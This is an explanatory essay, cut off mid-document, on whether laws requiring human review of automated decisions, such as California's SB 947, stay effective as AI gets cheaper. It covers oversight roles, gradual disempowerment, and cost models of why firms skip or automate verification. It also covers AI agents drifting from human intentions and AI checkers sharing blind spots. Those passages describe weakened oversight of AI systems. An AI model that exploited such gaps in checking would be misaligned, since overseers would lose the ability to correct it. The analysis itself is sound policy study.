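# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements as a Lasting Safeguard When AI Is Cheaper Than People

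## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a binding rule that a person must take part in a decision before it takes effect, or in a task before it is complete. Legislatures, regulators, armed forces and the parties to labour contracts write such rules, often for decisions and tasks that a machine could handle alone.

California adopted a human-in-the-loop requirement on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from July 1, 2027. Under the statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system (software that turns data about people into a score, a classification or a recommendation) to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such software must direct a human to corroborate the decision,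 using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software that analyzes a firm's timecards flags one employee as chronically absent. Before the firm can dismiss her, a reviewer, such as her manager, checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave. The firm may not then use the software's finding against her.

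In that case the rule works. But when the manager confirms a dismissal, the employee receives a written notice, which must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output. The notice would read the same whether the manager had spent an hour on her file, spent ten seconds on it, or asked a second program to check the first and signed whatever came back. Do such rules protect people, and will they still do so once AI does both the work and the checking for less than a person costs?

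The phrase "human in the loop" is older than current AI, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to several fields. In aviation it meant a user who had to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who authorised a consequential action. Machine-learning researchers used it for a person whose corrections and labels help to train a model. This last sense has little to do with safeguards, since a developer who pays people to label data is improving a product.

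### A rule, as distinct from a choice

Many firms keep people involved without being required to. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reported that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carried out tasks on the web, handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and that Goldman Sachs put human "checkers" on sensitive workflows. A company that sets up a checkpoint for its own reasons can remove it when those reasons no longer apply. Axios warned that the industry's promise of a human in the loop could turn out to be a placeholder.

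Interviews with practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) show the difference. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, supported keeping a human in the loop for now and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Another described defence surveillance, where national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, so developers cannot reduce that person's role to supervision however capable the system becomes.

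Many laws encourage human involvement without requiring it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish laws that require a human from laws that encourage one, for example through liability rules or by shielding a decision from legal challenge. They note that other laws discourage or prohibit human involvement. An employer that keeps a reviewer because lawsuits are expensive may dismiss the reviewer when that expense changes. The distinction between requiring and encouraging is not perfectly sharp, because a binding rule with a small penalty can also work like a price. The civil penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation, although courts can order other remedies too. Internal policies can also be hard to classify. A military directive counts as a requirement because it binds the officers who carry it out, even though the department that issued it can rewrite it.

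### Oversight requirements and staffing requirements

The rules differ in what the person must do. Under an oversight requirement, a person must review, approve or be able to override a machine's output. Under a staffing requirement, a person must be present or hold a job, whether or not they review anything.

Four examples show the range:

- Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes the ability to interpret, disregard and override their outputs.
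- Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions with serious effects on a person that are "based solely on automated processing".
- US Department of Defense policy requires that the design of autonomous weapons let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.
- Crew rules in transport fix the minimum number of people aboard, such as two pilots in the cockpit of an airliner.

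Only the crew rules are staffing requirements, and even they are partly about oversight, because a second pilot also checks the first. Still, the distinction affects how a rule works as automation spreads. One reviewer can meet an oversight requirement on paper while signing off thousands of decisions a week, unless the rule also limits the reviewer's workload. A crew rule ties the number of people to the number of flights. But someone who watches nothing and decides nothing can satisfy a pure staffing requirement. Such a requirement fits the "warm body" role, one of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop.

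### In, on and over the loop

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial distinction between "in" and "on" the loop, which doesn't help anyone design a procedure, with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it, a role they compare to a switch.

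The test is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose the software flags the absent employee on a Monday, and her manager is ill all week. If the manager is in the loop, the employee keeps her job because no dismissal can go out without a signature, but if the manager is on the loop, with until Friday to object, she loses it. Baum and Laux point out that these two arrangements are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. The scale treats the move from 5 to 6 as one more increment of machine authority, but for the employee it determines who bears the consequences when the manager fails to act.

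*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a person over the loop as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. This person does not handle individual cases. In the timecard example, a head of personnel might decide how many absences trigger a flag and then read the quarterly totals. She could notice that dismissals had doubled, but she would probably not notice the one employee on protected leave. If she did, the dismissal would already have taken effect.

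Usage is less settled for "over the loop" than for "in the loop" and "on the loop". Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC, 2020) uses "human-over-the-loop" for a supervisory role that others would call on the loop. Baum and Laux have no separate category for it and treat setting limits in advance and periodically reviewing logs as forms of on-the-loop involvement. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds an EU term, "human in command", for a person who holds ultimate authority over the system even when it acts autonomously.

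The same person can hold several positions at once, since each position applies to a particular decision rather than a whole system. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. A driver who must confirm every lane change is in the loop for lane changes. If the car picks its own route and the driver can overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so a person can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A firm can therefore truthfully claim to have a human in the loop when the claim holds for only one decision among many. The California statute's duty to corroborate, for example, covers discipline and dismissal but not the software that assigned the employee's shifts.

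The term "human-in-the-loop requirement" covers more than the rules that pass the causal test. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, and they would describe some of these as putting the human on the loop. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 also puts the human on the loop. The broad sense of the term is the useful one for asking whether such rules protect people. It includes any binding rule that requires human participation, wherever the rule places the person.

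### Presence, effective oversight and dependence

What a rule requires a person to do can differ from what it achieves. At a minimum, it ensures that someone is present, for example to sign the form or sit in the cab. Effective oversight is review by someone who has the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome, and who does change it when it is wrong. Nominal oversight is review that meets the rule on paper but almost never changes an outcome.

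Baum and Laux write that a person who must click "approve" for every decision is in the loop, because no decision goes through without them, but is not an overseer if they click without judgement. They therefore think that Article 14, which demands effective oversight, may protect people better than Article 22, whose wording a perfunctory reviewer could satisfy. They admit that effectiveness is hard to specify, because nobody has a ground truth for what is safe enough. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the phrase "human in the loop" itself, which in their view suggests safety while leaving unclear what the person does or achieves. They compare its use to greenwashing, the practice of making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

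Effective and nominal oversight can look alike from outside, because even a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right. Baum and Laux address this by describing an overseer who watches and deliberately does not intervene. This person does not change the output at hand but would have stopped a defective one. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether oversight is effective, and would need to know what the reviewer does with wrong outputs.

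Dependence is a different kind of protection, and it protects people as a group. A firm, state or army is dependent when it cannot function without the cooperation of many people. A firm that needs its warehouse staff has a reason to treat them tolerably, because they can quit or strike. The manager who confirms dismissals does not give them this protection. Even if she reviews every file carefully and saves the job of every worker the software wrongly flagged, the firm may need fewer warehouse workers each year, and those who remain will have less bargaining power.

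Of all rules, a staffing requirement comes closest to creating dependence on workers. If an airline may not fly without two pilots, pilots who refuse to work can ground it, even if the aircraft could fly itself. But this dependence comes from the law rather than the airline's practical needs, so it disappears if the law does. It is therefore weaker than the older kind of dependence, in which the work does not get done without people.

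### The safeguard claim

A lasting requirement is one that stays in force and keeps its effect. A rule can lose force through repeal, amendment, exemptions or court rulings, even if it was working well. It can also stand unamended for decades but lose its effect because reviewers start signing off without examining the decisions, or because the decisions that matter move to software outside its scope. Under SB 947, for instance, much will depend on when an employer "primarily relies" on software, and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the statute doesn't define the phrase.

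Supporters of these requirements tend to state the case for them briefly. "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around," Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the California bill, said in a statement that ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quoted. Set out as an argument, the safeguard claim runs as follows:

1. Human participation in decisions and work protects human interests, because people catch mistakes, answer for results or can refuse to cooperate.
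2. A binding rule brings about participation that protects in one of these ways, and not presence alone.
3. The rule stays in force even when those whom it binds could save money or gain an advantage without it.
4. The rule keeps its effect as AI takes over more of the work and more of the checking.
5. Therefore a human-in-the-loop requirement is a lasting safeguard of human interests.

The first premise can hold even if people don't decide better than machines. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that "not all humans are trustworthy". His objection is true, and it is a reason against relying on a reviewer to catch mistakes. It matters less when the purpose is to have someone answer for the result, and hardly at all when the purpose is to let workers or soldiers refuse.

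More of the dispute concerns the second premise. Crootof and colleagues warn of the "MABA-MABA trap" (the initials come from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at"). Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as though the strengths of each would simply add up. Crootof and colleagues argue that a human-machine system has problems of its own and that the law should regulate the whole system. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that the human-in-the-loop approach neglects the role of society as a whole in overseeing the system, because it suggests that putting an expert inside the system solves the problem of regulation.

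The claim that the safeguard is lasting depends on the third and fourth premises, but someone who doubts them can still support the requirements. They can keep the first two premises and argue more modestly that a requirement protects people for a limited period, perhaps long enough for courts, unions and legislatures to create stronger protections. That position is easier to defend, but its defenders must also say what those stronger protections would be.

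## How human participation protects people

The safeguard claim begins with the premise that human participation protects human interests. It can do so in four ways, and a requirement may secure one of them while missing the others:

- Correction: a person notices that a machine's output is wrong by the standard the decision ought to meet, and changes it before it does harm.
- Refusal: a person declines to carry out an order that they judge harmful or unlawful, and the order fails or stalls as a result.
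- Bargaining power: people get better treatment because those in charge need their cooperation and would suffer if they withdrew it.
- Responsibility: an identifiable person who had control over a decision must answer questions about it and can face consequences.

Human participation can protect people in several separate ways, as the example of a manager who reviews dismissals under California's SB 947 shows. She corrects the software when she finds that an absent employee was on protected leave. If the firm uses the software to find grounds for dismissing union organisers, and it makes no mistakes, she has nothing to correct and can protect them only by refusing to sign. She is also accountable, because she has to explain the decision if a court later asks why someone lost their job, but none of this gives the warehouse staff any bargaining power.

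An organisation has its own reasons to pay people to correct mistakes, since mistakes cost money. It has much less reason to pay for people who can refuse its instructions, which works against its wishes, or who can bargain, which raises its wage bill. A firm or ministry that can choose freely how to involve people will therefore tend to keep them correcting mistakes but remove their power to refuse or bargain.

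### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop narrowly, as an individual involved in a single algorithmic decision. They identify nine roles that a regulator might want this person to play, and one person often fills several. The right-hand column of the table matches each role to the four functions.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Function it can serve |
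|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adjust a general rule to an unusual case, or counter bias | Correction |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Correction |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Responsibility, if the reasons are the real ones |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | None directly, though it often works through correction or responsibility |
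| Accountability | Bear legal or moral liability | Responsibility, if the person had control |
| Stand-in | Demonstrate that someone has done something about the risks of automation | None |
| Friction | Slow the system down | None directly, but it leaves time for correction and refusal |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Bargaining power, if the work stops without the person |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | None directly |

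The case of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud, suggests that human review can correct some automated errors. MIDAS flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. If a claimant didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. Reviewers may well have caught many errors, although the reviewed cases could also have differed from the rest, and a 44 percent error rate is still poor. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

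Making a person responsible for a system is easier than ensuring they can correct its errors, but it is also easier to get wrong. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control of the steering without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues, writing in 2023, knew of no consequences for those who had developed or deployed it, the people best placed to prevent another collision. They borrow M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the captain's position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

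The opposite failure is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a system did. Researchers developed the idea of meaningful human control to close such gaps. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), this idea concerns how much influence a person should have over an action and how aware they must be of the facts and the moral stakes.

The dignitary role fits the four functions least well. The strong version of the argument for it is that a machine's decision treats a person as an object, so people such as defendants benefit from having a human decide their case even if every outcome stays the same. France bans automated decision-making in its courts. The weaker version of the argument is that a human can hear someone's side and consider their circumstances. This version therefore rests on correction and responsibility. A study by Kirsten Martin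 and Ari Ezra Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a human therefore risks making a decision look more legitimate without improving it.

Each role also requires different powers. A person correcting errors must be able to change the result, while a person giving reasons needs to understand the decision but needs no power over it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs neither. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state which role they intend. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the person has the right powers or whether the rule has worked.

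Refusal is not one of the nine roles, and bargaining power appears only as part of the warm body role, probably because the definition is narrow. Studying a single decision can show whether a person fixed it or answered for it, but a workforce's leverage or an army's reluctance to fire on a crowd becomes visible only across many people and many decisions.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Those two functions are central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or a whole economy, gives people what they want. Explicit alignment comes from actions people take to steer the system, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the system's reliance on human labour and thought.

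Their example of the implicit kind is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because growers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and the customer has money to spend mainly because someone needs their work too. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of it, so the economy consists largely of people working for other people. States also rely on people for taxes, administration and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces.

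The thesis of gradual disempowerment, that people could lose influence over society step by step without any sudden takeover, rests on six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Explicit human action and implicit reliance on human work keep them that way.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken.
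4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Economic power, for instance, can buy favourable policy.
6. If many systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, summarized the central idea to Rob Wiblin in August 2025, saying, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He also conceded that he could not conclusively explain why people would fail to keep even a small share of a machine economy's income.

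The third claim matters most to the argument because it makes explicit alignment depend on implicit alignment. Strikes are the clearest case. Kulveit and colleagues count a strike as an explicit way of steering the economy, but it works only if the employer cannot easily do without the strikers. Voting is a less clear case, since governments court retired voters even though few employers need their labour. A defender of the thesis could answer that pensioners live in states that still need most other citizens, and that nobody has seen what happens to elections when a state needs hardly anyone. That answer may be right, but it means that the evidence for this part of the claim is thin.

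Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the thesis, technology drives events while society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that the feedback loops in such scenarios all make matters worse, whereas historically people have interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them, which can slow or reverse a trend. He has a point, and laws like SB 947 are a form of opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Who is right may depend on timing, because many of the means by which people resist, such as strikes and mass non-cooperation, work only when employers and governments need those people. Jedlička's objection therefore becomes weaker as that need declines.

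Keeping people in the process may not be enough to preserve implicit alignment either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes the structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe from "situational" disempowerment, which happens to an individual using AI. It raises the possibility that teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. People would then still have jobs, but more and more of the important work would drift away from what they value.

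Kulveit and colleagues include laws that mandate human oversight in their list of remedies. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

### One officer, one idle worker and a thousand clerks

Three imaginary cases show how much each function depends on the number of people involved.

In the first case, an army consists of a million armed drones, and no drone may act until one officer approves. If each drone made one request a day, she would have to decide more than eleven requests every second, so her review could only be nominal. If the drones instead made only a hundred requests a day in total, she would have almost five minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. The requirement would then provide both correction and responsibility, because she could catch a mistaken target and a court could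 ask her why she approved a strike.

A human in the loop can also refuse, and one person's refusal can matter enormously. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this as disobedience in a system that favoured protocol. But Petrov's superiors did not want a nuclear war over a faulty warning. A government that does want its drones to fire on a crowd can dismiss the officer who refuses, and it needs to find only one replacement who will sign.

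The drone officer's bargaining power does even less to protect anyone else. A government with a million soldiers must pay and feed them, and mistreating the families and towns they come from is risky. If one officer controls the drones that replace those soldiers, the government only has to keep her content. If it cannot replace her, perhaps because only she can unlock the system, she can demand almost anything for herself. Everyone else would then have reason to fear her as well as the government.

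The second case is a fully automated factory that the law obliges to employ one worker, who has nothing to do. She corrects no errors, is accountable for nothing, and receives no orders that she could refuse. She benefits from the wage, but if she goes on strike, production continues and the factory saves her pay. She would be in a stronger position if the law forbade the factory to run without a worker present, because her absence would then stop the machines. But the owner could replace her with any other adult, unless a union or a licensing rule controlled who could do the job. Her leverage would also end if the law were repealed, as would the airline pilots' power to ground a flight.

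In the third case, a ministry can carry out an order only if each of a thousand clerks consents. Suppose the order is abhorrent and each clerk, deciding independently, has a 1 percent chance of refusing. With a single clerk, the order would go through 99 times in 100. With a thousand, the chance that all of them consent is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so even ordinary people with weak scruples would almost certainly block it.

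This calculation overstates the clerks' power, however. The same rule would also block good orders. If each clerk wrongly rejected just one proper order in a thousand, about 63 percent of proper orders would fail, and no ministry could work that way. Real organisations can lose some of their people and carry on. If this ministry could function with 900 clerks, an order would fail only when more than a hundred refused. If 1 clerk in 100 refused on principle, there would be only about ten refusals. To stop an order, the clerks would need a widely shared conviction or an organisation such as a union. People also do not decide independently, since fear can keep a whole office in line and one open refusal can encourage others. The ministry might also replace the ten who refused. Refusal therefore protects people most when an order needs many workers who are hard to replace.

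For correction and responsibility, however, one careful officer with enough time could well do better than a thousand clerks. Each clerk may assume that somebody else has checked the file, and an inquiry would find a thousand signatures and perhaps nobody who had really made the decision. Legislators who want all four functions would need to require different things of different people.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect human subordinates to question or override illegal or unethical orders, and that designers can likewise make AI systems refuse certain commands. It adds that people sometimes disagree about which orders a subordinate should reject, and that AI systems, on the usual view, cannot be morally accountable. Machine refusal might still stop some atrocities, and it could even be more reliable than human refusal, since software can't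 be deterred by the threat of a court martial. But whoever controls the software may be able to change its limits in every copy at once, whereas a government has to persuade or frighten each of a thousand clerks. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that automated enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the AI agents.

### Whose interests the person serves

The person in the loop is often not there to protect others. Crootof and colleagues point out that the "warm body" role puts the worth of the person in the loop ahead of the people the system affects. A rule that saves doctors' jobs hurts patients if the doctors do more harm than the software would, and a rule that keeps truckers at the wheel could cause more accidents. Professionals also have reason to present a wish to keep their jobs as a concern about errors. This can mislead lawmakers, who could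 demand better software instead if errors were the real concern. The job may still be worth protecting, but the argument for protecting it should then be based on what the job does for the worker.

Other participants serve their employer. A reviewer who has absorbed a company's culture and depends on it for promotion is unlikely to overturn outcomes the company prefers. This may do little harm to correction when the company also wants the error fixed. But it badly weakens refusal, because the firm that asks a manager to approve the dismissal of union organisers also pays her salary. Officials can also refuse for bad reasons, as when a clerk will not process a lawful application because she dislikes the applicant.

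The most serious objection is that human officials and soldiers have carried out atrocities, including genocide, when no machine could have done the work for them. If human participation reliably protected people, these atrocities could not have happened. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but reply that in every case the system still relied on people. People therefore kept some influence over it, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this view, a system's dependence on people limits how bad things can get and for how long, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone behaves well.

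This reply is sound but incomplete, because the limit is loose. A regime's eventual collapse does not help the people it has already killed. The limit also protects some people much more than others. Kulveit and colleagues write that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its security forces. That constraint does little for a minority that supplies few soldiers or officials, and a regime that wants to be rid of such a minority may find many other people willing to help. The state also does not need the cooperation of children or people too ill to work, so they rely on the law and on the affection of others whose cooperation it does need.

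## The argument that cheaper AI wears the requirement away

The view that oversight laws are mostly stopgaps rests on an argument about cost. It accepts that human participation can protect people. What it challenges are the third and fourth premises of the safeguard claim, that a requirement stays in force and that it keeps its effect. The argument has five steps:

1. AI comes to do a task at a much lower cost than a person.
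2. Human review then makes up most of the cost or delay that remains.
3. An organisation that skips or shortens the review gains on competitors that do not.
4. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it or to have it repealed.
5. A human-in-the-loop requirement is therefore a stopgap. It may buy time, but it will not last.

The last two steps come from Kulveit and colleagues, who warn that companies may have strong reasons to delegate authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". They add that such rules are much less effective if few countries adopt them. If some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to protect their people, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

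*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes much the same process and adds that it is hard to reverse. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, so managers hand over authority they don't want to give up. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI just to keep up. People lose the skills to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. If this is right, a requirement that lapses may be very hard to restore.

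### What a review is worth to the firm that pays for it

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims at $0.10 each. The AI gets 1 percent of them wrong, and each error costs $1,000, so errors cost an average of $10 per claim. The insurer can pay a reviewer $40 an hour to check the AI's decisions. A 10-minute review costs $6.67 and catches 30 percent of the errors, which saves an average of $3.00 per claim. A 20-second review costs $0.22 and catches 3 percent, which saves $0.30. These figures are illustrative.

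The insurer prefers the 20-second review because it would gain $0.08 per claim, whereas it would lose $3.67 per claim with a careful ten-minute review. The second step of the argument also holds here, since the ten-minute review would make up more than 98 percent of the insurer's cost of deciding a claim.

Two variations of this example each change one number. In the first, the AI improves and errs in only 0.1 percent of cases. In the second, the AI has its original error rate, but the insurer bears only a fifth of the loss and customers bear the rest.

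| Case | Ten-minute review (costs $6.67) saves the firm | 20-second review (costs $0.22) saves the firm | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 1% of cases, firm bears the whole loss | $3.00 | $0.30 | 20 seconds |
| AI errs in 0.1% of cases, firm bears the whole loss | $0.30 | $0.03 | No review |
| AI errs in 1% of cases, firm bears a fifth of the loss | $0.60 | $0.06 | No review |

The insurer drops the review in both changed cases, but for different reasons. When the AI improves, the review costs $0.22 and prevents only $0.03 of harm, so it is not worth doing. When customers bear most of the loss, the review costs $0.22 and prevents $0.30 of harm, but only $0.06 of that benefit goes to the insurer. In that case, a law requiring the review would make people better off overall.

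The ten-minute review costs more than it saves in all three cases, even counting everyone's losses. A legislature that still wanted to require it would need a reason other than the errors it catches, such as having a person who can answer for the decision or refuse to make it. The insurer's calculation does not include those benefits.

At the original error rate, the insurer would choose a ten-minute review over a 20-second one if each error cost it more than about $2,400. Above that threshold, requiring careful review costs the firm nothing extra, because it would review carefully anyway. But if the AI errs a tenth as often, the threshold rises to about $24,000. As the AI improves, a firm would therefore choose to review fewer decisions carefully.

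The example also shows why the incentive in the fourth step can grow over time. Compared with no review, a rule that really secured ten minutes of review per claim would cost the insurer $3.67 a claim at first and $6.37 once the AI had improved. On a million claims a year, the cost would rise from $3.7 million to $6.4 million. The insurer would need about 93 full-time reviewers for the careful review and about three for the glance, and it would save more by cutting the other 90 as the AI improved.

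### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this kind of comparison from one firm to a whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The paper models a continuum of tasks, labelled *i*, each with two costs.

The cost to automate a task is:

`c_A(i) = H_i / [K_C × (A + K_IP)]`

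Here `H_i` is the task's entropy, a measure of how many hard-to-observe factors determine whether the work is right. `K_C` is the stock of computing power, `A` is public knowledge, and `K_IP` is knowledge a firm keeps private, such as records of unusual cases. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate.

The cost for a person to verify the result is:

`c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm`

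In this formula, `w` is the wage of the person checking, `S_nm` is their stock of experience, and `t_fb(i)` is the feedback latency, the time it takes to learn the true outcome. A programmer learns of some mistakes within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but an investor in a new company may wait years. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because whoever vouches for the result remains liable throughout, even if the checking took only an hour.

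Two thresholds decide what happens to a task. Automation pays if it costs less than the human wage, so that `c_A(i) < w`. Verification is affordable if it costs less than the verification budget `B`, the most that anyone is willing to pay for safety on the task. Together the thresholds sort tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify (`c_H < B`) | Too expensive to verify (`c_H ≥ B`) |
|---|---|---|
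| **Cheap to automate (`c_A < w`)** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate (`c_A ≥ w`)** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The insurer's claims are in the Runaway Risk Zone if verification means the ten-minute review, since the review costs $6.67 and the insurer will pay at most $3.00 for it. Using AI without verification can be privately rational in this zone, because the firm keeps the savings from automation and its own share of the expected losses is smaller than the cost of checking.

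Catalini and colleagues then add up the tasks:

- `m_A`, agent measurability, is the share of all tasks for which `c_A(i) < w`.
- `m_H`, human measurability, is the share for which `c_H(i) < B`.
- `s_v`, the verifiable share, is the share that meets both conditions.
- `Δm = m_A − m_H` is the measurability gap.

The gap is meant to show how far AI's ability to act exceeds people's ability to check, but it can mislead as a measure of danger. Suppose AI can cheaply do half of all tasks, and people can afford to verify only the other half. Then `m_A` and `m_H` are both 0.5 and the gap is zero, although nobody can afford to check any of AI's work. The paper acknowledges this problem and notes that the size of the risk zone is actually `m_A − s_v`, which is 0.5 here.

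The harm from unverified work is:

`X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a`

where `L_a` is the amount of work done by AI agents and `τ` (between 0 and 1) is how closely those agents follow human intentions. In this formula `s_v` has to mean the verifiable share of the work that AI actually does, because otherwise the tasks left to people would count as unverified machine work. The harm is zero if the agents are perfectly aligned or if people can verify everything they do.

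The core of the model takes `B` as given. In an extension the firm chooses it, by minimising its spending on verification plus its own share of the harm:

`C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v(B)) × L_a`

`C(B)` is the cost of verification at budget `B`, and `ℓ` is how much of the harm the firm bears through lawsuits, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation. The firm's best budget rises with `ℓ` and with the amount of AI work, and falls as the agents become better aligned. As `ℓ` approaches zero, the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. The insurer likewise stopped reviewing both when it bore a smaller share of the loss and when the AI became more reliable.

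### Which results come from the assumptions

The paper's boldest conclusion is that an economy with humans in the loop is unstable. Much of that conclusion follows directly from how the two cost formulas are written.

Catalini and colleagues simplify the cost of automation to `c_A(i) = i / K_C` to prove that AI can eventually do every task at a lower cost than people. The share of tasks worth automating is then `w × K_C`, up to a maximum of 1, so enough computing power brings it to 1. The proof is correct, but it assumes that every task becomes cheaper in proportion to computing power and that no task has a minimum cost. The formula for the cost of human verification does not include computing power. If the cost of automation falls indefinitely and nothing in the verification formula makes that cost fall, automation must eventually outpace verification.

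People can reasonably be assumed to check slowly, though tools can make them faster, as the paper allows. Better records and monitoring can shorten the feedback latency, practice in simulations can build experience, and stricter liability can raise the budget. Some work is also far easier to check than to do, such as a mathematical proof. The gap widens only if automation gets cheaper faster than these measures make verification cheaper, and none of the paper's propositions establishes that it will. People could also lose the experience they need for checking because AI does the work they used to learn from, but this depends on how much practice replaces that work.

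The core model holds wages fixed, but AI that replaces workers could push them down, which would make review cheaper. The insurer would choose ten-minute reviews over 20-second ones if its reviewers earned less than about $17 an hour. Once the AI errs in only 0.1 percent of cases, that threshold falls to about $1.70. Catalini and colleagues expect the pay of the best experts to rise instead. If pay rises more than in proportion to experience, the most experienced reviewers cost more per verified result even though they work faster, a problem the paper calls "verification cost disease".

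The model also treats a task as either verified or not. The insurer could choose between two depths of review, and the cheaper one, a glance, missed 97 percent of the errors. The glance still counts as affordable verification by the model's test, since it costs $0.22 and is worth $0.30. The verifiable share could therefore rise on paper while firms checked less thoroughly. A requirement that does not specify what counts as a review has the same weakness.

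AI can do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues write the cost of verification in that case as:

`c_H*(i) = min[w × t_fb(i) / S_nm, ξ / K_C]`

where `ξ` is the amount of computation that a check requires. The firm uses whichever checker is cheaper, and as computing power grows this will be the machine. Suppose a second program catches 30 percent of the insurer's errors for another $0.10 a claim. It saves $3.00, so the insurer will certainly buy it. The ten-minute human review now has fewer errors left to find and is worth only $2.10, assuming that the reviewer still catches 30 percent of what remains.

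The paper objects to this arrangement because two similar models may share blind spots. It models this risk as a penalty, `κ_corr`, that multiplies the speed at which AI drifts from what people want, and it assumes that the penalty is much larger than 1. The concern is plausible, since a program trained on the same data as the one it checks may accept that program's mistakes. But an assumed penalty is not evidence of how bad the problem is. If the two programs fail in different ways, the penalty could be small, and the economic case for a human reviewer would weaken further.

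The model explains well why a firm might stop checking and identifies what would change that decision, but it gives no dates. Its four formal propositions follow from assumptions rather than data, and the paper describes its account of firms deploying too much unverified AI as a sketch, with a full treatment to come.

### Whether AI makes a finished task cheaper

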